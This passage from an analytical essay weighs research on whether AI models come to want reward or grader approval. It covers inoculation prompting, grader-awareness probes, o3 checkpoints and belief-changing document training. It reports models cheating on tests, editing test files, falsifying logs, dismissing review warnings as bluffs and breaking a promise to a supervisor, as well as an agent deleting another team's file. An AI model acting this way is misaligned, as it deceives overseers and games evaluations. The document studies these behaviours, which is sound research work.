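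| Training prompt | c at the start | c at the end | Cheating in training, at the end | Cheating later, without permission |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No permission | −4.6 | 2.9 | 95% | 95% |
| Permission | −4.6 | −3.1 | 95% | 4% |

Both models end up cheating equally often in training. If c also controls other kinds of rule-breaking, only the first model will misbehave more widely. Real networks have far more than two such numbers, and nobody knows whether any of them works like c.

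So two models can earn reward for the same cheats and end up with very different dispositions. This is evidence that the reward a model receives does not by itself determine what it comes to want, as we would expect from Turner's argument about what an update strengthens. However, there are several ways to dispute this conclusion.

One response is that the two models may not have received the same reward. In the toy calculation, the model with permission cheats half the time from the start, so it reaches 95% after fewer updates. MacDiarmid's models chose their own actions, so their reward histories could have differed in the same way. For a cleaner comparison, an experimenter could train two copies of a model on the same cheating attempts with the same rewards, changing only the prompt. The updates would still differ in size, because training changes a model less when it was already likely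 to act that way, but that difference would come from the prompt and the model, not the rewards.

Another reply is that permission changes what the reward measures. If the prompt allows any method of passing the tests, a model that cheats has done what it was asked, and its high reward is accurate. A model that cheats without permission is rewarded for ignoring instructions, and one that cheats with permission is rewarded for following them, so perhaps each learned what it was rewarded for. This seems right, but it supports the conclusion, because the numerical reward was the same and what each model learned from it depended on the instructions.

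A more serious difficulty is that the tests measured misbehaviour, which is at best indirect evidence of desire. Both models might want reward. The one with permission to cheat might have learned to want it without learning to think of itself as a cheat, and it would then behave well in any test where misbehaviour brought no reward. Inoculation prompting shows that reward doesn't determine a model's general character. To show that it doesn't determine whether a model desires reward either, researchers would have to offer both models a way of raising their reward that no prompt had mentioned, and see whether they took it equally often.

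Like the coin player, the two models are a reason not to count the reward code as part of the agent. If it were part of the agent, Arpaly and Schroeder's original theory would imply that both models have the same intrinsic desire, however differently they behave.

### Reading about reward hacking

The documents a model was trained on earlier can also affect what it learns from reward. In *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, Hu, Wright and colleagues used a language model to write two large sets of documents. One set described a fictional Claude that was driven to maximise reward and often hacked. The other described a Claude that tried to do what users intended and never hacked. Neither set contained an example of hacking. The researchers then trained several models further on one set or the other and gave them office-like tasks with some temptation to cheat.

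| Largest model in the series | Hacked | Reasoned about getting reward |
|---|---|---|
| Before the documents | 4.7% | 0.5% |
| After documents about a Claude that hacks | 9.1% | 7.3% |
| After documents about a Claude that never hacks | 3.5% | 2.2% |

In the last row, the model thought about reward more often but hacked less, which makes it the most interesting result for a tampering test. Hu and colleagues attribute this to documents stating that following the user's intentions was the best way to maximise reward. If a model believed those documents, it could want reward and still behave well.

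The effect varied between models. A model of Claude's smaller Haiku class changed in much the same way as the largest model, but the second-largest didn't hack more after training on the documents about hacking, and nobody knows why. "Hacking" here also included mild faults, such as pretentious language in a description of a painting. A more serious test let models overwrite the code that graded their programs. The Haiku model tried to do so in 0.09% of cases after training on the documents and 0.02% without them. Later training of the kind developers use on their products reduced these attempts to about zero, but some slight increases in milder hacking remained.

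These figures bear on the worry that AXRP's host raised with Hubinger, that writing about AI safety might teach models to misbehave. Such writing can do so, at least in large amounts. The documents about hacking totaled about 150 million tokens, or pieces of words, and the models were trained on them three times. In an ordinary model's training data, such writing is a tiny part of the whole.

In a further experiment, Hu and colleagues took models that rarely reasoned about reward and trained them on a toy task that encouraged hacking. All of them hacked more afterwards, but those previously trained on documents about a Claude that hacks also reasoned about reward much more often than the others. Similar training had produced similar cheating with different reasoning behind it. This complements the evidence from inoculation prompting because it measures reasoning about reward directly. However,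 the models trained on the documents may have only learned to play the character described there, and written about maximising reward because that character would.

### Models that represent their graders

A model can seek its grader's approval only if it represents the grader, and many models mention the grader in their reasoning. MIRI, a research institute that warns of catastrophe from advanced AI, reports in its survey *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) that agents reason explicitly about fooling the grader and sometimes cheat while referring to the instruction not to. The survey also quotes a finding that in 72% of hacking episodes the model writes a rationale, often presenting the cheat as legitimate problem-solving.

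Anthropic has looked for the same thing in its own training runs. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8, a report on the model's safety and abilities, describes an early version that had to add a post to a shop's social media schedule. There was no mention of grading, though the bare test computer may have been a hint. The model listed what "the grader" would probably check and used the list to decide what to include. In another task, the user asked it to schedule a lesson for a date that had already passed. The model considered whether the grader's clock might show an earlier date, and did not ask the user about the problem.

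Anthropic says that the model, at that stage, seemed to prioritise appearing to succeed over actually succeeding. Its researchers found no clear cases of such reasoning in the finished model, which also behaved better than its predecessors. When Opus 4.8 summarised flawed coding work, it left out important problems 3.7% of the time, compared with 27.6% for Claude Mythos Preview, an earlier and more capable model.

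A model that doesn't write about graders may still represent them internally, so Anthropic's researchers used a tool that translates a network's internal activity into short English descriptions. They sampled tens of thousands of training episodes, applied the tool at 50 random points in each, and had a version of Claude judge whether the descriptions concerned a grader. In about 5% of episodes, the descriptions concerned a grader even though the prompt hadn't mentioned grading and the model never wrote about it. In about 0.5% of all episodes, including some whose prompts did mention grading, the model appeared to be adapting its behaviour to exploit the grader.

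Both figures are rough. The tool sometimes invents things, and Anthropic doesn't trust the method to give precise rates. The 5% could be too low, because 50 points are a small part of a long episode. A model can represent a grader without caring about it, just as a student can know that an essay will be marked without writing it for the mark.

Researchers have to interfere with the representation to find out whether it affects behaviour. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two releases of a single model, describes such an experiment on another version of that model. The researchers recorded the network's activity on the words "The Assistant is writing code" and again on a sentence which added that the assistant was in training and would be graded. The difference between the two recordings is a direction in the network's activity that corresponds roughly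 to awareness of a grader. The researchers then suppressed activity in that direction while the model worked on coding tasks, weakly enough to leave the quality of its output almost unchanged.

The model became less likely to flag minor decisions as judgement calls, draw attention to its own good conduct, or declare that it was following the user's instructions. The part of its reward that depended on its behaviour also fell, most of all when the researchers suppressed a direction built from a sentence about exploiting a language-model grader. The model's solutions to the coding problems stayed mostly the same.

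This is better evidence of reward-seeking than a count of cheats, because it ties a representation of the grader to behaviour the grader rewards. But the change in behaviour was mostly in presentation. The researchers had also picked tasks where they thought exploiting the grader was likely, and they found much less grader awareness on other coding tasks.

The researchers also found little grader awareness in real use inside the company, and it rose over the course of training. When they rewrote training prompts to look more like real use, the three habits became less common, but grader awareness fell only modestly. Something else in the prompts must also have been setting off the habits, which complicates the explanation that the model performs for graders and stops when it is dealing with users.

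Even where the grader representation does cause the behaviour, there are at least two possible explanations. The model might want the grader's approval and work out how to get it, or training might have taught it to adopt a certain style by reflex when it sees signs of a grader. A model that wanted approval should stop declaring its obedience if it learned that this grader disliked such declarations, whereas a model acting on reflex should continue.

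### Cheating rates in late 2026

By the end of 2026, some models cheated far more often than others. In December, the AI security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which includes a test of 20 models in 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the scenarios span 11 environments and that Gray Swan ran each variant five times. The table combines Gray Swan's published figures with others from Faisal and from InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

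| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

Gray Swan counts other behavior besides tampering with a score. In one run Faisal describes, an agent that was supposed to free up storage deleted a large file that another team was still using. The agent may have wanted only to free up storage, so a high rate on this test can come from carelessness about side effects as well as from an interest in reward.

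Rates also depend on the task. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) counted a model as cheating in its cybersecurity tests if it went outside the task's scope or broke the rules. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* reports cheating rates for several models over 475 runs each, including 14.1% for GPT-5.4 and 9.1% for Claude Opus 4.7. The true rates may be higher, because AISI used a language model to detect cheating and it may have missed some. When asked afterwards, most of the models didn't admit to doing anything wrong.

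### What a low rate leaves open

The 0.8% figure for GPT-6.2 Astra fits both a model that wants its tasks done and one that wants approval. The first would have little reason to cheat, and the second could produce the same figure if it was careful.

Suppose a model wants only approval. Honest work succeeds with probability s and earns 1. A cheat also earns 1 if nobody notices, but with probability q the grader notices, and the model loses L. The model does better by cheating when

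(1 − q) − qL > s

If honest work succeeds 30% of the time and L is 1, the model should cheat whenever the chance of detection is below 35%. If honest work succeeds 90% of the time, it should cheat only when that chance is below 5%. Its cheating rate will therefore fall as it becomes more capable or its graders become more likely to catch it, even if its desires stay the same. Training that penalises the cheats graders catch might make a model more honest, or it might make the model better at predicting which cheats they will catch.

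Warnings also lower the rate of cheating, and that is just as hard to interpret. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) gave 22 models 23 cybersecurity tasks under three prompts. Cheating fell from 33.0% to 8.5% under the strictest prompt, which included a list of forbidden behaviours and a warning that cheating meant automatic failure. We would expect this drop if the models wanted to respect the user's wishes, since they now knew exactly what those were, but also if they wanted to pass, since they now knew that cheating would make them fail.

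Some of the remaining behaviour looks more like caution than respect for the rules. As the prompts grew stricter, cheating shifted from searching the web for answers, which even the milder warning had explicitly forbidden, to probing the system that ran the test. Kouremetis also found that four models cheated more after a warning, perhaps because the list of forbidden methods showed them ways to cheat. We would not expect this increase from either desire.

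A more direct comparison comes from a small test in November 2026, in which Claude Fable 5.2 cheated less when told that it was being tested. A model that wanted only to get the task done should work the same way whether or not it is being tested, so the difference is some evidence of a desire for approval. But a model that wanted to do what people asked might take the mention of a test as a sign that the rules were strict, just as a person might look up an answer at work but not in an exam. The test was also too small to provide strong evidence.

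To separate these explanations, researchers need cases in which the model knows that the grader rewards something other than what the user wants. A model that cares about the task should do what the user wants even when it is sure that the grader will mark it down. If it wants approval instead, it should do what it thinks the grader rewards, and change its behavior if it comes to believe that the grader rewards something else.

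## OpenAI's o3 and its beliefs about the grader

In 2026, researchers at OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, created cases of this kind for o3, a reasoning model OpenAI had released the year before. They changed what the model believed about its grader and checked whether its behaviour changed too. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) is the main account of the work. Most of the experiments used checkpoints from before the model's release, which let the researchers compare o3 early and late in its training.

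### o3 before its safety training

The checkpoints come from reinforcement learning that aimed only to make o3 more capable. OpenAI had not yet given the model any safety training, so it may have behaved quite differently from the o3 that people later used.

Over this period, the model thought increasingly about how people or programs would judge its work. Schoen and Nitishinskaya of OpenAI call this metagaming in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), after players of tabletop games who use knowledge from outside the game to choose their moves. Metagaming increased both in tests of the model's abilities and in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The model wrote that it might be in an alignment test in 2% of those tests at first and 20.6% later, although its training had not included alignment tests. It also searched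 more often for files that might contain a grader, and wrote more about "watchers" and a "scoreboard" that were not part of the task.

Longer reasoning doesn't explain the increase. In a task that pressed the model to falsify logs, metagaming rose steadily while its reasoning stayed about the same length. Successful cheating is also unlikely to be the cause, because OpenAI observed very little of it in training during this period.

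However, thinking about a grader is different from wanting its approval. In one test, the model could lie to a safety board about its survey answers. It thought about rewards and oversight much more at the end of the period than at the start, but it misbehaved about as often.

### A number that earns a reward

*A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* describes a small test in which the user asks for an even number, but a field elsewhere in the prompt indicates that odd numbers earn a reward. The model can't tamper with anything, but it has to choose between the instruction and the reward. The late checkpoint followed the hint more often than either the early checkpoint or the released o3, and this held when the researchers reworded the instructions. Højmark and colleagues give an example from a reversed version, in which the user asked for an odd number and the late checkpoint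 answered 4.

To test whether the model would act on any conspicuous clue, the researchers renamed the field. The model followed the hint more and more over the course of training when they called the field "score" or "grade", but not when they called it "cost", "loss" or "evaluation". It was therefore responding to what the field meant. When the researchers wrote the hint in Brainfuck, a programming language made up entirely of symbols such as plus signs and brackets, the late checkpoint decoded it by reasoning alone and then followed it.

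The model might have wanted the reward, but it might also have taken a reward for odd numbers as a sign that whoever set the task wanted an odd number, and a "cost" as a sign that they didn't. The researchers therefore added statements that following the hint would be misaligned and that they didn't want the model to do it. Even as they made these statements more emphatic, the late checkpoint still followed the hint some of the time.

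One version of the prompt threatened to check a stated percentage of answers for compliance with the user's instructions. This had some effect, but the model sometimes followed the hint even when a check was almost certain. This may be what we should expect of a model that wants reward and believes the hint, though the researchers found it surprising. If an even number earns nothing, an odd number is the better choice whenever the chance of a check is below 100%, unless failing a check carries a penalty.

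In another version, the prompt warned that a person would review the model's reasoning whenever it broke the user's instructions. The late checkpoint still followed the hint in some cases, often after reasoning that the warning was a bluff because there were too many answers for people to review. At other times it concluded that the developers wanted to see whether it was cunning enough. A model that reasons like this may be trying to get a reward or trying to guess what people want, and we can't tell which from its answer alone.

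The released o3 followed the hint less often, which could mean that safety training removed its interest in reward or taught it when to hide that interest. In the comments on *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward*, one of the researchers suspects that the released model often holds back because it thinks it is in an alignment test, since it discusses this at length in its reasoning. Results from other tests are mixed. In the task with the logs, metagaming fell from 54.9% to 2.7% of cases between the late checkpoint and the released model, and falsification fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. In a task that asked the model to solve an impossible coding problem, metagaming fell only from 62.1% to 58.3%. OpenAI doesn't know how much of the larger drop in metagaming comes from better motives and how much from the model not writing such thoughts down.

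### Reward-seeking as a matter of degree

Højmark and colleagues define reward-seeking as the degree to which a model represents its grader and acts on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. They use "grader" broadly, to include a program that scores a test or a monitor that watches a model in use. They measure reward-seeking by how much a model's behaviour would change if its beliefs about the grader changed.

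The agent steering the boat in *Coast Runners* got a high score, but it doesn't count as a reward-seeker because it had no concept of being scored. A language model that always marks difficult tests as "skip" might likewise be cheating from habit, while a reward-seeker might never cheat if it believed that its grader rewarded honest work. The same model may also seek reward only in some settings. For example, it might think about graders when it writes code and about the user when it chats.

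The simplest way to change a model's belief about its grader is to put the new information in the prompt. Højmark and colleagues tried this with short programming problems. They told the model that the grader preferred one coding style and that users or OpenAI's leadership preferred the opposite, then swapped the preferences and measured how much the model's style changed. Both checkpoints favoured the grader's style, but the late one didn't consistently favour it more. When the preferences were in the user's message, the preference for the grader's style over users' rose from 56 percentage points in the early checkpoint to 69 in the late one, while the preference for the grader's style over the leadership's went from 50 to 48. When the preferences were in the instructions that rank above the user's message, the early checkpoint favoured the grader's style more.

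A model can also recognise a prompt like this as a test. GPT-5.5, a later model that did have safety training, favoured the grader over users by 40 points and over the leadership by 19. After the researchers added one line hinting at a hidden problem in the task, it slightly favoured users and the leadership instead, by 5 and 9 points respectively. In one transcript, it raised the possibility that the grader's stated preference was a trap.

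Højmark and colleagues concluded that prompts can detect reward-seeking but can't show which of two models has more of it. One of their reasons was that the prompts didn't show the increase over training that they expected, whereas their preferred method did. This is a little circular, because a method's results are weaker evidence if researchers chose it partly for giving the answer they expected. They also had other reasons. For example, the late checkpoint had become worse at following instructions of any kind, which would make it respond less to a prompt whatever it wanted. But a lot depends on whether their preferred method works on models whose aims they already know.

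### Two copies with opposite beliefs

The researchers used synthetic document finetuning, which changes a model's beliefs by training it on invented texts that treat a claim as true. They first described a world in which, for example, OpenAI's graders reward list comprehensions, which build a list in a single line of Python code. A language model broke the description into separate facts and expanded them into about 4,600 documents, such as news articles, memos and textbooks. A second set described another party with the opposite preference, such as users who prefer to build lists with a multi-line loop.

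The researchers then trained one copy of the model on both sets, about 20 million tokens in all. A second copy learned the reverse, that the grader rewards loops and users prefer comprehensions. Later prompts didn't mention the preferences to either copy, so nothing in the task suggested a test. The researchers searched about 80,000 of the models' answers for signs that a model thought the information was planted and found only one, though a model could have had doubts without writing them down.

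The experiments used four parties: the grader, language model users in general, OpenAI's leadership, and a fictional European law that the researchers expected to matter least. Besides the choice between comprehensions and loops, the experiments included choices between single and double quotation marks and between two ways of handling errors. The researchers chose matters of style so that a model would have little reason to prefer one option except to please someone.

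The documents describe what each party wants but not how AI models behave. A copy therefore can't simply imitate behavior described in them, as the models in Hu and colleagues' experiment may have done. It has to work out for itself how to respond to a grader that favors double quotation marks.

At first, Højmark and colleagues gave each copy a belief about only one party, and the results were misleading. One model, which they had trained to please OpenAI's leadership, read that European law required comprehensions. It reasoned that the leadership would want to obey the law and wrote comprehensions, even though a belief about European law should have had little effect on it. Models changed their style by about the same amount whichever party the documents described, so the changes didn't show whom a model was trying to please.

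Even a perfect way of changing beliefs might have this problem. A model that only wants to help users could reasonably infer that users want whatever the grader rewards, just as a model might infer from a reward for odd numbers that the person asking wants an odd number. Giving the model a second belief, that users want the opposite of what the grader rewards, prevents this inference.

### The log-odds gap

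Suppose G is the grader, D is the other party, f is a style such as comprehensions, and ¬f is the opposite style. R(G_f, D_¬f) is how often the copy that believes the grader prefers f writes in that style. R(G_¬f, D_f) is how often the other copy does. The gap is

Δ_f = logit R(G_f, D_¬f) − logit R(G_¬f, D_f)

where logit p = ln(p / (1 − p)), the natural logarithm of the odds.

For example, if the first copy writes comprehensions 80% of the time and the second 40%, their odds are 4 to 1 and 2 to 3. The first odds are six times the second, so the gap is ln 6, or about 1.8. If the rates are 98% and 90%, the difference is only 8 points, but the gap is still about 1.7. This measure helps because a model that already writes comprehensions nearly all the time can't increase its rate by much, however strong its motivation to please the grader. To avoid infinite values when a rate is 0% or 100%,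 the researchers add one imaginary answer in each style before calculating the odds.

| What guides the model's style | Grader prefers comprehensions, users prefer loops | Grader prefers loops, users prefer comprehensions | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| The grader's preference | comprehensions | loops | positive |
| Users' preference | loops | comprehensions | negative |
| Habit | its usual style | its usual style | about zero |

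The table is a fair comparison only if the documents for the two parties are equally convincing and memorable. The researchers matched the amount of text closely, but some documents may still be easier to believe. In one invented transcript, an OpenAI sales executive partly credits the company's use of double quotation marks for a $4.2 million contract.

### Models with planted aims

To test the method, the researchers trained three versions of the open model gpt-oss-120b, each to satisfy a different party. They gave the model tasks in which satisfying the grader, users and OpenAI's leadership required different actions, and told it which one to satisfy. They kept the cases in which it followed this instruction, rewrote its reasoning to remove any mention of the instruction, and trained the model on the result.

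On short Python problems, the method identified the right party for all three models. With comprehensions, for instance, the grader-pleasing model leaned towards the grader over users by 81 percentage points. On three other sets of tasks, the method was also right for the grader-pleasing and leadership-pleasing models, but the user-pleasing model leaned slightly towards the grader over users.

Højmark and colleagues blame the model more than the method. The original gpt-oss-120b already favoured the grader, so training had to overcome that preference, and it did shift the model towards users on all four sets of tasks. They also think the model trained to please users learned its aim less thoroughly than the other two did. When asked directly whom it was trying to please, it named users 82% of the time, while the other two named the parties they were trained to please 99% and 94% of the time.

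But the models' choices don't support this last point. In new tasks with conflicting wishes, before any training on the documents, the user-pleasing model sided with users 72% of the time, the grader-pleasing model with the grader 67%, and the leadership-pleasing model with the leadership 70%. With only 54 cases for each model, these rates are too close to rank, but they aren't evidence that the user-pleasing model was weaker. The method may therefore miss a real disposition to please users, or make a model look more interested in the grader than it is. This would make it more reliable for comparing versions of a model than for judging whose wishes a single version favors.

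### The change over o3's training

The researchers trained 36 copies of each of four o3 checkpoints, one for each combination of three matters of style, six pairs of parties and two directions. They tested the copies on 14 sets of coding tasks. Ten of the sets involved a moral conflict, such as whether to disable a monitor, but the researchers scored only the style of the code.

Averaged over all 14, the model leaned further towards the grader at the late checkpoint than at the early one, whichever other party the grader was compared with. The model's lean in pairs without the grader changed comparatively little, so training had not simply made it more responsive to anyone's preferences. The table gives the probability, based on the sampled answers, that the lean towards the grader grew between the two checkpoints.

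| Tasks | Grader against users | Grader against leadership | Grader against European law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short Python problems | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Coding with a promise to a supervisor | 1.000 | 0.994 | 1.000 |
| Coding with an ethical dilemma | 0.171 | 0.886 | 1.000 |
| Longer programming exercises | 0.658 | 0.806 | 0.598 |
| Average of all 14 sets | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The increase was clear in some settings and doubtful in others. In the ethical dilemmas, the model's tendency to favour the grader over users probably shrank. These probabilities account only for the limited number of answers, not for chance differences between rounds of document training, because each setting had only one round. Those differences are probably small. When the researchers repeated the training five times in one setting with a smaller model, the final rates stayed within 4 points of one another,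 though the five sets of documents overlapped heavily.

The late checkpoint might have leaned further towards the grader only because it remembered the documents better. Every checkpoint could state the grader's preferences when asked directly, but the late checkpoint mentioned them more often in its reasoning during the tasks. In the ten tasks with a moral conflict, it did so in about 11% of its longest pieces of reasoning, compared with about 1% for the early checkpoint. The researchers therefore repeated the comparison using only answers in which the model correctly recalled a party's preference. The average lean towards the grader still grew, with a probability of at least 0.997 against each party. But this check excluded nearly all of the early checkpoint's answers in the ten added tasks, and some tasks dropped out completely.

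The checkpoints almost never mentioned what users, the leadership or European law preferred. This might be because o3 cared about the grader, since people also tend to remember what matters to them. The planted models behaved similarly. The one trained to please the leadership correctly said what European law preferred only 27% of the time, but it was right every time when the researchers trained it on the same documents about the law without the competing ones.

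A simpler possibility is that graders have more to do with code than users or executives do, so thinking harder about code brings graders to mind. Højmark and colleagues suggest testing this by setting the grader against PEP 8, the official style guide for Python, but haven't done so. The ten tasks with a moral conflict are some evidence against this explanation, though they still required the model to write code.

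These results bear on Turner's prediction that reinforcement learning won't spontaneously produce direct reward optimisation. OpenAI didn't set out to make o3 care about its grader, but o3's behaviour came to depend more on what it believed the grader rewarded. The early checkpoint already showed some of this tendency, so training may have strengthened it, as Christiano's reply to Turner would lead us to expect. Turner's prediction could still be correct, because a model can respond to its grader's preferences without caring mainly about reward.

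### Keeping a promise

Using the wrong quotation marks harms nobody, so the researchers ran a version with a conflict over honesty between the grader and OpenAI's leadership. One copy of each checkpoint learned that the grader rewards finishing a task at any cost and that the leadership wants honesty. The other copy learned the reverse.

Each copy then had to finish a coding task that required a file-editing tool. To get access to the tool, the copy had to promise a supervisor never to use it. It could keep the promise and report that it couldn't finish the task, or break the promise and finish. The first two columns of figures show how often each copy broke the promise.

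| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants the task finished | Difference | Log-odds gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points | 0.7 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points | 4.2 |

The late checkpoint nearly always kept its promise when it believed that the grader rewarded honesty, even though it had also learned that its developers wanted the task finished. If training had only made o3 more willing to lie to finish its work, the checkpoint should have broken its promise often in both conditions. Someone who saw only the copy that believed the grader rewarded honesty might have concluded that the model valued keeping its word.

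In one transcript from the 87% condition, the model recalled that the leadership treated any broken commitment as a failure. It reasoned that the grader would run unit tests and that an honest report would fail them. It made the promise, described what it was about to do as deception, and used the tool. The researchers chose this transcript for its clarity, so it doesn't show how common such reasoning was.

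After the document training, the late checkpoint broke its promise about as often in the 87% condition as it had before, but the early checkpoint broke its promise much less often than before in both conditions. Højmark and colleagues suspect that reading so much about honesty made both copies more honest. This makes the individual percentages hard to interpret, but it doesn't explain why the difference between the two copies was so much larger late in training. They found the same pattern in a task where the model could avoid a penalty by falsifying reports to a regulator.

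### Models trained to cheat

If the method measures an interest in the grader, it should give a higher figure for models that have learned to cheat their graders. Redwood Research had trained two such models for another project by rewarding them whenever their code passed unit tests, and both learned to edit the test files. Højmark and colleagues had no part in that training, so these models were a fairer test of their method than the ones they had made themselves.

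On short Python problems that could be solved with either comprehensions or loops, the original gpt-oss-120b leaned towards the grader's preferred style by an average of 33 percentage points, and the version that had learned to cheat leaned towards it by 86. For Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, the average rose from 2 points to 15. The documents didn't mention editing tests, so a habit of editing tests can't explain why the models changed their coding style to suit the grader.

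Redwood already had the impression that gpt-oss-120b picked up reward-seeking faster and reasoned about it more openly, which fits the larger increase. But after the document training, the Kimi model edited the test file in 13% of cases, compared with 2% for the gpt-oss model, even though the Kimi model leaned much less towards the grader. The gpt-oss model also cheated in other ways, such as writing code that gave a wrong answer only where a faulty test required it. Ranking the two models by how often they edited the file would therefore have given the wrong order for how much they cared about the grader.

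### Compared with offering a chance to tamper

People usually infer what someone wants from how their actions vary with their beliefs. If a woman looks for a mango wherever she thinks there is one, we infer that she wants a mango. But a plain tampering test gives a model only one belief, that tampering will raise its reward, and records one choice.

A single choice can come from habit, as it may have in Denison's experiment. The o3 experiment gives two copies of the model the same task but opposite beliefs about the grader. A fixed habit, or the model's own preference about quotation marks, affects both copies equally and so cancels out when they are compared.

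The o3 experiment has two other advantages. A model may decline to tamper to avoid getting caught or because it doesn't know how, but any capable model can switch to single quotation marks, and doing so breaks no rule. Choosing a style also doesn't create the desire to please the grader, whereas pressing the pedal may have created the desire in Olds's rats. The document training taught each copy to predict text and never rewarded it for writing in the grader's style. If the copy wrote that way, the disposition to please the grader probably came from its earlier training.

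On the dispositional account, there is a fairly good case that the late checkpoint wanted the grader's approval in these coding tasks. The model had no opportunity to raise the reward signal without earning approval, so the experiment doesn't show that it wanted the signal itself. A model that wanted approval might refuse to overwrite its score, because a score it wrote itself would not be approval. What the model wanted is unclear on Schroeder's reward-based account, which ties desire to what drives a creature's learning, because the experiment measured only what guided the model's choices.

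### Untested settings and hidden aims

The evidence for an increase comes from one training run of one model, mostly on short programming tasks. OpenAI notes that metagaming has also increased during more recent training runs, but reasoning about oversight doesn't always change what a model does. A reader of *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* objected on the forum LessWrong that safety training would probably have made the model care more about the leadership's wishes, and that it was odd for the leadership to have a strong policy on quotation marks.

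The first point is a good reason not to apply the percentages to the released o3. The second could explain why the model favoured the grader over the leadership, since a program that checks style is more believable than a chief executive who does. It doesn't explain as well why the lean towards the grader grew. When Højmark and colleagues asked the early and late checkpoints to rate the documents for realism on a scale from 1 to 20, the late one gave ratings 0.2 to 0.9 points lower for all four parties. However, a model's stated rating may not reflect how far it absorbed a document.

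A gap near zero is harder to interpret than a large one. It could mean that the model doesn't care about its grader, or that it never recalled the planted belief. In the promise task, Kimi K2.5 mentioned the preferences about error handling in only about 1% of its answers, and it almost never used the style that the documents recommended, whichever party was supposed to like it. The researchers also had to revise their documents and training method many times before they got consistent results. A developer who used the method on a new model and found no gap wouldn't know whether the model or the documents were responsible.

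The method also can't show why a model wants approval. A model might want it for its own sake, or because a low score could lead its developers to change some other aim it has. Either way, it would use single quotation marks for a grader that rewarded them. The definition of reward-seeking is meant to cover both motives.

Different documents might help show whether a model wants approval for its own sake or as protection. Researchers could use them to teach a model that its grader still scores every answer, but that the scores no longer affect its training or whether anyone uses it. A model that wanted approval for its own sake should keep pleasing the grader, while one that wanted it as protection would no longer have a reason to. The late checkpoint would be hard to test this way because it reasons at length about what any mention of reward might really mean. Many people who saw that reasoning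 concluded that the model only wanted reward for the task in front of it. The researcher who commented on *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* disagrees and thinks the right conclusion is "we can't tell what it is".

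## What the cases share and which desires they can tell apart

The table compares eight cases, from rats with electrodes to o3. Its last column lists the explanations that fit the evidence.

| Agent | Could it tamper? | Did it represent the reward channel? | What it did | What may explain it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rats with electrodes | Yes, with a pedal | Almost certainly not | Pressed up to 7,000 times an hour | A desire for something the current mimics, such as the taste of food; attraction to the pedal; a desire created by earlier presses |
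| Ring and Orseau's planners with a delusion box | Yes | Yes, by design | Three of the four used the box | The objective their designers wrote: reward, certain observations or correct predictions |
| Cohen's agent with the box and camera | Yes | Yes, but unsure which part set its reward | Would hold up a card | A desire for the signal; an experiment; hedging |
| Everitt's agents that use their present reward function | Yes | Yes, by design | Left the function alone, though some resisted correction or would fake its inputs | A desire for whatever the function rewards; indifference |
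| The tomato agent and the coin player | Only the tomato agent | No sign of it | Used the bucket; ran past the coin | Habit; a desire for watered-looking tomatoes, or for going right |
| Denison's model | Yes | Partly, though its instructions conflicted with the file | Rewrote its reward function in 45 of 32,768 trials | Habit; imitation; confused repairs; a weak desire for reward |
| Coding models in real training | Often | Some did | Cheated at very different rates | A general readiness to break rules; a reflex; a desire for approval |
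| o3 before safety training | Not in the main tests | It represented its grader | Often did what it believed the grader rewarded | A desire for approval, for its own sake or as a means |

We know what the ideal agents pursue because their designers wrote it down. Wherever learning shaped the agent, at least two explanations remain.

Apart from the ideal agents, only Denison's model and some of the coding models had both a chance to tamper and some understanding of their reward channel. Earlier training had rewarded many of them for cheating, so habit could explain much of what they did.

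Most of the desires in the last column are for something other than the reward signal, such as a taste, the look of some tomatoes or a grader's approval. To choose between them, we need to know what makes a learned state be about one thing rather than the others that always occurred with it.

### Near and far objects

During the cleaning robot's training, clean floors produced clean-looking photographs, which produced high numbers. Suppose training left the robot with an internal state that rises as the floor gets cleaner, and the robot acts to keep that state high. The state could be about the floor, the photograph or the number, and the robot's behaviour in training fits all three.

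Cohen's near and far models raise a similar question, but his agent considers both hypotheses and can test them. A simple learner has no hypotheses, so something else must determine what its state is about, if anything does.

Philosophers call this the problem of distal, or far, content. In *Do Constancy Mechanisms Save Distal Content?*, Garson asks what makes a mental representation about a snake rather than the snake-shaped pattern on the retina. He distinguishes this from the question of which property the representation attributes to its object. For example, a toad's brain might represent a worm as a snack or as a small moving thing. Similarly, a robot's state might be about the floor but represent it only as free of visible dirt, in which case the robot would push dirt under a rug.

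### What a state was recruited to indicate

The philosopher Fred Dretske looked for the answer in how a state came to have its effects. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content*, he started from the idea of indication. Under suitable background conditions, a state R indicates C if

P(C | R) = 1

A ringing doorbell indicates that someone is at the door, as long as only people ring doorbells. If squirrels start ringing them too, the sound no longer indicates a person.

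Indication leaves no room for error, so Dretske proposed that R represents C if R was recruited to cause a movement because it indicated C. The philosopher Stephen Stich describes how conditioning creates the link between such a state and a movement. Butlin gives the example of a bird that tries a red pellet, finds it tasty and learns to peck whenever it sees one. The visual state that goes with red pellets now causes pecking because it indicated pellets during learning. If someone later scatters red beads, the bird will peck at those too, and we can say it has mistaken them for pellets.

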